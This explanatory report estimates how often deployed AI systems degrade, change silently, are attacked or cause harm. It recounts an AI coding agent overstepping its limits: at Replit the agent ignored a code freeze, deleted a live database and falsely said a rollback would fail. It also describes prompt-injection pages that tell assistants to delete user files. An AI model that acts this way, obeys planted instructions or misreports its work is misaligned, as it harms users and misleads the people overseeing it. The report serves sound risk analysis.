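Some performance measures can fall even when the model is no worse. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model whose PR-AUC fell from 0.881 in the first month of testing to 0.777 over twelve months. PR-AUC depends on how common the predicted event is, and the share of denied claims fell from 45% to 33% over the same windows. The ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

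Changes in who is measured can have a similar effect. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* found a modest drop in the AUC of a model that predicts deaths after surgery. The original data included outpatients and the new data covered a different group of patients, which may explain some of the drop.

### Language models and newer text

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, and text written after that date gradually becomes less like its training data. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) measured the effect of this drift using news articles from 2012 to 2016, comparing a model trained once, in January 2012, with a model updated every month.

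Their measure was perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gives to the $i$-th word that actually appears in a text of $n$ words, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

On text from later months, the stale model's perplexity was 30% higher than the updated model's. Lower perplexity means better predictions. For example, a model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.10 has a perplexity of 10, and a 30% increase, to 13, lowers that probability to about 0.077. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

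The researchers then asked whether an owner could avoid the decline without any new data. They tried averaging the parameters of past models, shrinking the latest model's parameters towards zero, and extrapolating the parameters' recent direction of change. They tested these methods on news and on four other kinds of data, including satellite images and the titles of scientific papers. No method consistently beat using the latest model unchanged.

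Shrinking helped on the news data but not on the other datasets. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model, and when the researchers used future data to find the best step, that step was often small or even backwards. An owner who wants a model to stay accurate over time will probably need new data.

It is uncertain how far this applies to current products, because the models had between 70 million and 770 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, many of which can also search the web. Madaan and colleagues do cite earlier work in which some models' performance fell to nearly random on material that appeared after their training. But a rise in perplexity isn't necessarily a problem for the user, since a model that has become worse at predicting the wording of the news may still read the salary on a payslip correctly.

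### When the provider changes the model

The provider of a hosted language model may also change the model. In the best-known early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that those versions were explicitly different. The 2023 study therefore can't show how often a provider alters a version it has promised to keep fixed.

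Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers. An endpoint is the address to which a customer sends requests for a particular model. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. These endpoints also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely replies. These values vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24, and flagged a change only when the difference was very large for that endpoint.

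They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, the combined time for which they had watched the endpoints:

$$\frac{37}{42.8} \approx 0.86 \text{ changes per endpoint per year}$$

If changes happened independently and at a constant rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year ($1 - e^{-0.86}$). Rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks had a rate of 2.2 changes a year, while OpenAI had no detected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable because their parameters are public.

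The true rate could be higher, because the strict criterion would miss small changes, or lower, because two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model and another was probably a superficial change in how the software labels tokens. The audit covered only endpoints that return probabilities, a minority of those on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models. No provider confirmed a specific change. Nebius said that it makes changes regularly but, like Lambda, wouldn't give details, and Fireworks and xAI didn't reply.

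None of the 37 is a known failure either, because the method detects changes in a model's output but not whether the output has become worse or what caused the change. On three occasions in 2025, the chatbot Grok gave users of the social network X answers shaped by altered standing instructions. xAI blamed two of the alterations on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor might have detected all three, but distinguishing an insider's act from a misconfiguration would have required an investigation.

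Newer audits work on more endpoints. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the text of the replies. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model changes which one it favors. They found such prompts for most of the endpoints they tested and demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that stability differs widely between providers that offer a model under the same name, and also within single providers.

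A provider may have a motive to hide a change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how providers could secretly replace the advertised model with another, and notes that a dishonest provider could mix replies from both to confuse an auditor. Honest providers also differ from one another. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), they choose their own randomness settings and add their own standing instructions, usually without documenting either. A difference between two providers therefore doesn't prove that one of them is cheating.

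### When a decline becomes a failure

A lower AUC or a higher perplexity is only a measurement. It becomes a failure when quality crosses a limit that the use requires. Suppose 98% of the hypothetical bank's screening decisions are correct at launch, and the share falls by 0.25 percentage points a month. If $A_0$ is the starting accuracy, $d$ the monthly loss and $L$ the limit, the month of failure is

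$$t_f = \frac{A_0 - L}{d}$$

With a limit of 95%, the model fails after (98 − 95) ÷ 0.25 = 12 months. With a limit of 92%, the same model fails after 24 months. If the bank retrains every 18 months, it will record a failure under the 95% limit but not under the 92% limit.

The choice of AUC limit affects the failure date less when the decline is sudden. The sepsis replica with Epic's inputs had an average AUC below 0.70 from 2014–2016 onwards and below 0.55 only in 2017–2019, so limits of 0.70 and 0.55 seem to give failure dates years apart. But if the AUC dropped from about 0.72 to below 0.60 when the codes changed in October 2015, limits of 0.70 and 0.60 would both give that date.

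The choice of measure can change which systems count as failing. Among Kopanitsa's four systems, only system D fails if failure means a fall in AUC of 0.06 or more. If failure means a calibration slope below 0.8, systems A and B fail and D passes. The four systems ran for a total of six to eight system-years, so the failure rate is between 0.13 and 0.17 a year under the AUC limit and between 0.25 and 0.33 under the calibration limit. Four systems are far too few for a reliable rate, and both limits are arbitrary, but even with more data the rate would still depend on the limit.

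A useful performance limit is based on the consequences of error. The Australian hospital could tolerate an error of seven beds a day if it kept ten spare beds, but not if it kept three. A limit on AUC would not have triggered an alarm there, because the AUC improved.

Quality can also cross a limit more than once. The slowly declining model of hospital deaths exceeded a preset cost limit at several points in its ten years. An assessor has to decide in advance whether to count repeated crossings as one failure or several. One workable rule is that a failure begins after two bad months in a row and ends after two good ones. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping the system, which gives the owner time to investigate before the system goes offline.

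### Why owners find out late

To measure accuracy, the bank needs the correct answers, or labels, which often arrive long after the decisions. In Kopanitsa's study, labels usually arrived within 1 to 3 days for system A, but took 3 to 14 days for system B, 7 to 30 days for system D, and 2 to 8 weeks for system C.

Suppose the bank learns after three months whether a document was genuine. Its model's accuracy falls below the 95% limit in month 12, but the labels for that month arrive only in month 15. The harm done in between depends on how quickly accuracy fell. If the branches screen 500,000 documents in those three months and accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 94.25%, the bank makes about 1,900 more wrong decisions than it would at 95%. If a new form had cut accuracy to 85% overnight, it would make 50,000 more.

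The bank also needs enough labels. If it checks 500 documents a month and the true accuracy is 95%, the standard error of the measured value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.0097$$

or about one percentage point. A true accuracy of 94% could therefore easily measure as 95%. At a loss of 0.25 points a month, several more months may pass before the decline is distinguishable from chance. Checking 7,600 documents a month would reduce the standard error to a quarter of a point, but somebody has to check them.

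Some labels never arrive, and the model's own predictions alter others. A bank that accepts high-scoring documents without a human check may never discover a forgery if the customer repays the loan. In a hospital, a correct warning can lead doctors to treat a patient who then doesn't deteriorate, and the warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

Owners can get an earlier warning from measures that need no labels, such as the share of missing inputs or the delay before laboratory results reach the model. In Kopanitsa's study, these measures changed before or alongside the decline in calibration. The bank could respond to such a warning by checking a few hundred recent documents by hand, which would give it labels within days instead of months.

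## How often deployed AI systems are successfully attacked

Published counts of attacks on AI systems range from five incidents that a group of 139 practitioners could describe to more than 91,000 connections to decoy servers, counted as attack sessions over about four months. An assessor needs to know how often per year attacks on one deployed system cause harm. Neither count measures this, and for now an assessor can only estimate it roughly.

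### Attempts, successes and harm

An attempt is any deliberate attack, and a success is an attempt that works. A success is harmful if someone loses something as a result, such as money or private data. A demonstration is a success that researchers achieve on a test copy, or with the owner's consent, to prove that a weakness exists.

The yearly rate of harmful attacks is

$$\lambda_{harm} = a \times s \times h$$

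where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the chance that a success causes harm.

Suppose forgers send the hypothetical bank 200 altered payslips in a year. The model accepts ten of them, so $s$ is 0.05. Seven of those ten customers repay their loans and three disappear with the money, so $h$ is 0.3. In the same year, the bank pays a security firm to test a copy of the model.

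| Quantity | The bank's year |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 forged payslips |
| Successes | 10 accepted |
| Harmful successes | 3 loans lost |
| Demonstrations | 40 of 50 test forgeries accepted, no money lost |

The bank's rate is 200 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 3 harmful attacks a year, or 0.075 for each of its 40 branches. If the assessor used the testers' success rate of 80% instead of the forgers' 5%, the estimate would be 48 a year. The testers succeed more often because they can study the model and try many versions of each payslip.

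Statistics on ordinary cyber crime show how much these quantities can differ. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses. In the previous 12 months, 43% had identified a breach or attack of some kind, 19% had been victims of a cyber crime, and 3% had been victims of a cyber crime other than phishing. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0. An assessor who used the 43% as the likelihood of a crime such as hacking or ransomware would overstate it about fourteenfold.

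The victims reported a median of three cyber crimes in the year but a mean of 19, so a minority must have suffered far more than the rest. If attacks on AI systems are as unevenly spread, an average value of $a$ will be too high for most owners and far too low for a few.

### What practitioners had seen by 2022

The best-known attempt to count attacks on machine learning without relying on press reports is a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of an AI-based workflow, product or system, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then asked for a short description.

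| What the respondent described | Respondents | Share of 139 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning itself | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another security incident, such as stolen computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |
| Total | 24 | 17.3% |

Three of the five attacks were evasion, in which someone changes an input so that the model gets it wrong. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused these on purpose. The remaining two attacks were poisoning, or tampering with the training data. One respondent reported that workers at a partner company, who felt threatened by automation, were stalling or sabotaging data labelling.

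The share falls to 2.2% without the two doubtful cases and rises to 10% if all nine unclear replies are counted as attacks on machine learning. Even if the sample were random, sampling error would make five cases out of 139 compatible with a true share between about 1% and 8%.

This sample wasn't random. Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit that developers use to test models against attacks. Nine people declined because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their field, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in attacks. Another person declined because of confidentiality, so an incident may have gone unreported. Most of the researchers worked at universities and study such attacks professionally, which gives them some stake in the subject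 seeming important, although the low count they reported hardly exaggerates its importance.

The 3.6% figure also isn't a yearly rate, because the question covered each respondent's whole experience. The answers don't show how many systems that experience included. Well under half of the respondents said their organisation had had models in production for a year or more, so many of them had little exposure to attacks on deployed systems.

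In another reply, a respondent described a misconfiguration that could easily be mistaken for a poisoning attack. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model did worse than the old one, and the respondent blamed a badly configured filter.

Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents how likely an attack on their AI systems was within 12 months. 17.2% rated the likelihood as high or very high, and 49.6% rated it as low or very low. An assessor can't put these ratings into the formula, because nobody told respondents what frequency "high" meant. The ratings may also have little to do with experience, since respondents who had encountered a circumvention were not significantly more concerned about any particular attack. To check the answers, the researchers included an invented attack in which the training data deletes a model that doesn't exist yet. Respondents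 rated it as clearly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

### Who can reach the model

The attacks that outsiders can attempt on an AI system depend on what access its owner allows. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could read, change or query in one of their projects.

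| Access that outsiders had | What it allows | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and the model's parameters | Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 4.1% |
| Inputs but not the parameters | Evasion by trial and error or guesswork | 34.6% |
| Training data and inputs | A backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen answer | 4.7% |
| Inputs and outputs | Copying the model through queries | 35.3% |
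| Nothing | None of these attacks | 25.1% |

The rows overlap, and about a quarter of the respondents left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered.

Query limits further restrict which attacks are possible. Of 11 published evasion attacks that don't need the model's parameters, eight required between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 29% of the respondents allowed outsiders at least 100 queries. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this limited access may help explain why their earlier survey found so few incidents.

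The researchers also warn that real exposure may be higher, since they asked only about channels that practitioners know of. Almost half the respondents adapted a model that someone else had trained, and an attacker could have planted a backdoor in it beforehand. Others collected training data from public websites, where anyone may be able to alter it.

The figures also date from 2023, and the survey excluded people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Anyone who knows the address can send text to an assistant that reads email, even if its owner would truthfully answer that no outsider can query the model. The survey therefore probably understates how many of today's systems an attacker can reach.

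### Why a success rate in a test is not a frequency

Suppose one input in a million makes a model fail, and the system receives 100,000 inputs a year. If inputs arrive at random, chance produces

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1 \text{ failures a year}$$

or about one a decade. An attacker who knows the input can produce a failure this afternoon and another tomorrow. For that attacker $s$ is close to 1, so the number of failures depends almost entirely on how often they choose to submit the input. An accuracy test on randomly selected documents can estimate the 0.1 but reveals almost nothing about the attacker.

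The software developer Simon Willison applies this reasoning to filters that detect prompt injection. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an adversary will look for the attacks it misses and needs only one to steal private data. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

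Willison is right about a persistent attacker with a particular target. But many attackers send one text to thousands of systems and never look at the results, and against them the same filter would reduce 100 successes to one. "Effectively worthless" is therefore too strong for an assessor estimating the yearly total of successful attacks. A filter's effect on that total depends on the mix of attackers and how quickly they adapt.

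A high success rate in a laboratory can overstate the risk to deployed systems. Suppose researchers who know the models' parameters can fool 90% of those they test. If only 4.1% of deployed systems give outsiders the necessary access, as in the 2023 survey, the attack would work on about 3.7% of deployed systems. That figure is the share of systems that are vulnerable. Estimating how often attacks succeed would also require the number of attempts.

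Collections of cases often combine demonstrations with real attacks. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), prepared by the consultancy Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, includes 23 case studies. Some are from real life and others are proofs of concept, so fewer than 23 are attacks on working systems. The assessors say that a shortage of suitable cases limited the conclusions they could draw.

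### Breach surveys that ask about AI

The most widely quoted recent figures come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute conducts. IBM sponsors and analyses the study. It also sells security products, so it benefits if the results alarm readers.

IBM first asked organisations about breaches of AI models or applications for the 2025 edition of its *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Of the 600 organisations surveyed, 13% reported such a breach and another 8% didn't know whether they had suffered one (IBM, 2025). In the 2026 edition, the share reporting a breach was more than 20% of 602 organisations (IBM, 2026). A summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, gives the figure as 21%.

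All the organisations in both samples had suffered a data breach, so the 21% is the share of breached organisations with a breach involving AI. The share of all organisations must be lower. If 5% of all organisations suffered a data breach like those in the samples in a year, about 1% would have one that involved AI (0.05 × 0.21). If 20% did, the share would be about 4%. We can't tell from the British survey which figure is closer, because its 43% includes phishing emails that did no damage.

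Wider use of AI or better detection of breaches could explain the rise from 13% to 21% without any increase in danger. If half of the organisations used AI applications in the first year and 80% in the second, the share of AI users that had an AI breach would be about 26% in each year. Better monitoring alone could also, in principle, have produced the 2026 figure, because the 13% who reported a breach and the 8% who didn't know add up to 21%.

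IBM also counts more than attacks on models. Baker Donelson describes the category as incidents that compromise AI systems, training data or infrastructure, which would include an intruder copying the database behind a chatbot. The most common causes in 2026 were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). If incidents involving both misconfiguration and attack were classified as misconfiguration, at least the cloud misconfiguration cases would be removed from the attack count, reducing the 21% to about 15%.

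The study provides some evidence on $h$, the chance that a successful attack causes harm. In 2025, 60% of the AI-related incidents led to compromised data and 31% to operational disruption. If either counts as harm, $h$ is between 0.60 and 0.91, depending on how much the two groups overlap. These values are probably too high for attacks in general, because a study of data breaches is less likely to include organisations where the attack had no significant consequences.

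It also hints at how strongly access controls affect success. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, while 40% of all organisations in the study had such controls on their models and data. In a group of 1,000 breached organisations, that implies the following:

| | Organisations | With an AI breach | Share |
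|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI access controls | 600 | 193 | 32% |
| With AI access controls | 400 | 17 | 4% |

The eightfold difference is suggestive but uncertain. Staff may decide only after a breach that their controls weren't proper, which would exaggerate the difference. Organisations that don't use AI probably count as lacking controls, which would understate it. The two percentages may also come from differently worded questions.

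DSIT and the Home Office found that 31% of British businesses used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, and that 24% of this group, or about 7% of all businesses, had practices to manage its cyber risks. The survey's summary gives no figure for attacks on AI systems. The departments sell no security products, and their sample represents British businesses with an online presence, apart from sole traders. If they added a question about breaches of AI systems, the results would be a better basis for a national estimate than IBM's.

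### Losses from prompt injection

IBM reports an average loss of $5.89 million for security incidents in which attackers used prompt injection. The figure is based on victims' own reports. IBM's summary doesn't give the number of victims, so readers can't tell whether the average covers three or 30.

The figure is an estimate of severity, so an assessor can't derive a frequency from it. It may also include costs that have little to do with the injection. The average breach of any kind cost $4.99 million, so the injected instructions may have added less than $1 million, or nothing if the cost was higher only because the victims were large companies. IBM, which published the figure, sells data security products and links to them at the end of the same page.

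The amount lost is known in only a few public cases, such as the reported $200,000 Morse code theft in the AI Incident Database. These cases prove that prompt injection can cause financial loss but, like other counts from press reports, they can't be used to work out how often attacks succeed.

IBM's headline figure that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled" refers to attackers who misused AI for impersonation or malware. It doesn't measure attacks on AI systems, since the targets need not have had any.

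### Probes and planted instructions

Security companies can observe attempted attacks directly with a honeypot, a decoy server that looks like a real one. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. GreyNoise sells threat information, so it has a commercial reason to publicise large numbers.

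SecurityWeek reports that a single campaign, which began on 28 December, produced 80,469 sessions in 11 days, or 88% of the total. Two internet addresses generated all of the campaign's sessions, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions*. One person could have run both addresses, so the number of sessions doesn't show how many attackers there were.

The attackers were looking for misconfigured servers that would give access to language models. These probes would have failed against a correctly configured server, however often the attackers repeated them. GreyNoise believes that security researchers or bug bounty hunters ran the other campaign, although it doesn't rule out worse motives. Some of the remaining sessions may therefore be closer to demonstrations than to attacks.

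Honeypots are useful for estimating $a$ for a server on the open internet if the company also reports the number of decoys. They can't be used to estimate $h$, because a decoy holds nothing worth stealing. A bank whose model runs on an internal network would get none of this traffic unless somebody exposed the server by mistake.

Attackers can also carry out prompt injection by leaving instructions on a web page for an AI system to read. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known patterns of such instructions. Most early matches were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these, SecurityWeek reports, which left pranks, attempts to influence search results or keep AI agents away, helpful guidance and some malicious instructions.

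Malicious prompt injections found on web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a Google post excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages told an assistant to delete all the files on its user's machine. Google's analysts thought this unlikely to work and attributed most of what they found to individuals experimenting or playing pranks. They probably missed some of the more skilful attacks because they left out social media and searched only for known patterns. Google also sells AI assistants that browse the web, so it has a commercial interest in finding the threat manageable.

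A planted instruction counts as an attempted attack only when an AI system reads it. Suppose one page in 100,000 contains a malicious instruction and an assistant reads 50,000 pages a year. It would read an average of 0.5 malicious pages a year, and if one in 50 of the instructions worked, it would suffer 0.01 successful attacks a year. A 32% rise in malicious pages would increase this to about 0.013. The increase matters more to an owner of 10,000 assistants, who would expect 132 successful attacks a year instead of 100.

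### Are attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

The low counts may be accurate, because many owners give outsiders little or no access to their models. Several practitioners in the 2022 survey also doubted that anyone would gain enough from attacking their models, and criminals can often make money more easily with a phishing email. *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an ASIS International trade magazine article summarising IBM's 2025 study, describes evasion attacks as rare but potentially very damaging.

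In the literature review *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) writes that attacks on machine-learning systems happen significantly more often than many practitioners realise. She cites an earlier publication for this and gives no count of her own. The claim is plausible because many attacks, like the forged payslip, leave nothing unusual in the access log.

Conventional breaches also take a long time to discover, an average of 183 days according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. If every breach took exactly that long to find, a company reviewing the past 12 months would know of only about half the breaches in that period. The average excludes breaches that nobody ever found.

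Businesses may not report the attacks they know about. DSIT and the Home Office found that 40% of businesses that had a breach or attack had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the company. They caution that their figures exclude attacks that businesses didn't identify or weren't willing to disclose.

Detection and reporting multiply. If $d$ is the share of successful attacks that the owner detects and $r$ the share of detected attacks that the owner reports, then

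$$\text{actual successes} = \frac{\text{reported successes}}{d \times r}$$

If $r$ is 0.4, two reported attacks imply ten actual ones when $d$ is 0.5 and 100 when $d$ is 0.05. No survey has produced a usable value of $d$ for AI systems. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The researchers discarded the question because the answers clustered around 50, which suggested guessing.

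Owners could measure $d$ themselves by planting attacks. The bank might add 50 marked forgeries to its normal work over a year without telling its fraud staff. If the staff notice ten, $d$ is about 0.2, and four real forgeries noticed in the same year would imply about 20 successes. This works only if the planted forgeries are about as good as the real ones.

Two independent searches can also be used to estimate how many attacks went undetected. Suppose the fraud team finds 20 accepted forgeries, a separate review of old documents finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The review found half of the fraud team's cases, so its 15 are presumably about half of all cases, which makes the total about 30. The two searches found 25 between them, so about five were missed by both. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious forgeries.

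Old logs are worth searching again whenever detection improves, and Anthropic's review of its past security tests is a model for doing so. If similar reviews of customer-facing systems found almost no successful attacks, that would support the view that attacks are rare. If recorded attacks rose sharply after an owner installed better monitoring, while the number of attempts recorded by decoys stayed steady, that would suggest earlier attacks had gone unnoticed.

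The bank can also check its count of attacks against its losses, but only for some attacks. If hundreds of forged payslips were getting past the bank, defaults among new borrowers should eventually rise above the expected level. Copying the model or extracting customers' data from it causes no loss that the bank would notice, so a low count of those attacks is much weaker evidence that they are rare.

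## AI agent incidents with and without an attacker

Surveys of attacks leave out failures that no attacker caused, and companies' records of operating faults seldom mention attackers, so the two kinds of incident are hard to compare. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds into one catalogue and labels them under the same rules. Of the 72 catalogued incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker.

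The catalogue is part of ROGUE-AI, a project at Texas A&M University, and covers only AI agents. An event counts if an agent took an action through a tool, such as running a command or sending a payment, and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. A chatbot that gives bad advice doesn't qualify, and neither would the hypothetical bank's screening model, which only scores documents.

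### From 253 reports to 199 incidents

Wang and colleagues used AI models for most of the work. The models searched the web in six rounds for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, merged duplicates, and then checked each incident against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation.

| Stage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Collected | 253 |
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 |
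| Confirmed after a correction | 76 |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 |
| Unconfirmed | 7 |
| Verified (168 + 76) | 244 |
| Eligible for replication | 199 |

Almost a third of the records needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. In one of the two contradicted incidents, an AI agent had reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation found that human error was the cause, but a count based on headlines would have included the incident.

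Wang and colleagues included an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and researchers could reproduce the incident without training a model. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. Their catalogue therefore can't show how common misconfiguration is among all AI agent failures. If a provider's wrong setting garbles an agent's output, as happened with Claude in August 2025, the incident doesn't count because the agent made no harmful choice.

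Two language models from different vendors labelled each incident, and a third chose the label when they differed. When several causes applied, the models chose the one closest to the agent's decision, so an agent's mistake was more likely to be recorded as the cause than the settings that made it possible.

As a check, the third model labelled the 72 real-world incidents again without access to the existing labels. Its new labels matched the existing ones for 66 incidents on whether there was an attacker (a kappa of 0.68) and for 55 on the root cause. If all six disagreements about attackers were resolved in the same direction, the number of incidents without an attacker would be between 56 and 68, still a large majority. The check is not fully independent, because the same model had settled earlier disagreements. One researcher also read 30 incidents chosen at random from the whole catalogue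 and agreed with both labels every time.

### Harm in practice and harm in demonstrations

| Evidence | Incidents | No attacker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in real use | 72 | 62 | 10 |
| Researchers' demonstrations on products | 89 | 1 | 88 |
| Vendors' own evaluations | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| Attack campaigns in threat reports | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 199 | 90 | 109 |

The split in the two rows above the total is inferred from the totals, on the assumption that every attack campaign had an attacker.

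Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only two of the 72 incidents that caused real harm. Of all 199 incidents, including demonstrations, 55% involved an attacker, compared with 14% of the 72 that caused real harm.

The 14% is probably too low, because some kinds of harm are easier to notice than others. Data loss, the most common harm in real use (32 incidents), is usually obvious. The demonstrated injections mostly disclosed data (44 of 76), which is harder to notice because the original stays in place. Harmful attacks would be as common as harm without an attacker only if they were about six times less likely to become public (62 ÷ 10). That is possible, but many of the agents' own mistakes also stay private, since a developer who restores a deleted folder from a backup in ten minutes has little reason to write about it.

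Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, an increase of about 40% in the monthly rate. Agents did not necessarily become more prone to mistakes, since the same failure rate would produce the sevenfold rise if people gave them seven times as many tasks. Part of the increase may also reflect what companies chose to publish, since 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker across both periods appear to come from vendors' own evaluations.

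### A catalogue with a more even split

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Attacks in real use caused harm in 92 records, and failures without an adversary caused harm in 87. Some of these records involve self-driving vehicles or people who acted on an AI system's bad output. Of the records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 involved harm: 44 from attacks in real use, 34 from failures without an adversary, and three from security research that affected real people or companies. Failures without an adversary therefore account for 42% of these 81 records, compared with 86% in the ROGUE-AI catalogue.

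Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Wang and colleagues kept the ten attack campaigns separate from real-world harm. Including all ten would lower their share of incidents without an attacker to 62 of 82, or 76%. They also excluded agents with malicious owners, whereas the registry includes misuse among its possible triggers. The registry's searches covered vulnerability advisories and threat intelligence, which mainly concern attacks. The people who compiled the registry disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, so the company has an interest in attacks looking common.

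The registry's count of demonstrations also depends heavily on who publishes. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the registry's figures, like other incident counts, can't show how often agents fail.

Both catalogues are consistent with attacks being either a minor or a major cause of harm. But in each, agents' failures without an attacker account for at least two fifths of the known harm, so an assessment that considers only attacks would miss a large part of the risk.

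### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the company SaaStr was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which builds software from a user's instructions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr's account, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. After some of its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the production database, which held live business data.

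The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

The SaaStr incident illustrates the two most common causes of harm in real use. The first, "wrong target" (23 of the 72 incidents), is when an agent acts on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount. At SaaStr, development work reached live data. The second, "unchecked authority" (21 incidents), is when an agent takes a drastic step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. At SaaStr, nobody had to approve the deletion. The incident also fits a third label, "instruction disregard" (seven incidents), because the agent broke the freeze. The labellers used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied, so the exact split between these causes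 depends partly on their rules.

Another deletion is a clearer example of an agent acting on the wrong target. During a server migration, the agent Claude Code ran a command that destroyed the live website of DataTalks.Club. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that the backups were also lost, and mentions the lack of manual review and backup checks.

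An agent can also lose an instruction it had been following. One user told an email assistant to suggest deletions but not make them. When the conversation grew too long, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

### Rebuilding an incident with and without the hazard

News reports often blame a particular hazard, such as a database shared between testing and live use, without showing that it mattered. Wang and colleagues tested such claims by building two offline copies of each incident. One copy contained the hazard and the other, a matched control, was as similar as possible without it. For a model $M$, a hazard $H$ and a harm $h$, the effect of the hazard is

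$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

where $do$ means that the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of observing it.

In the Replit replication, a user reports a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's documentation says that the tests and the live site use the same database, and the tests recreate a table in it. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair deletes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. A program inspects the database afterwards, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

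Across the models, agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, never did so in 60 repeated sessions. The events leading to the deletion also differed from those SaaStr described, where the agent ran destructive commands after queries came back empty. The replication therefore supports the claim that a shared database is dangerous, but is weaker evidence about why the original agent deleted the data.

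The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each condition three times on each of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the controls. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figures were 64 of 357 sessions and 1 of 549, so

$$\tau_M = 0.179 - 0.002 = 0.177$$

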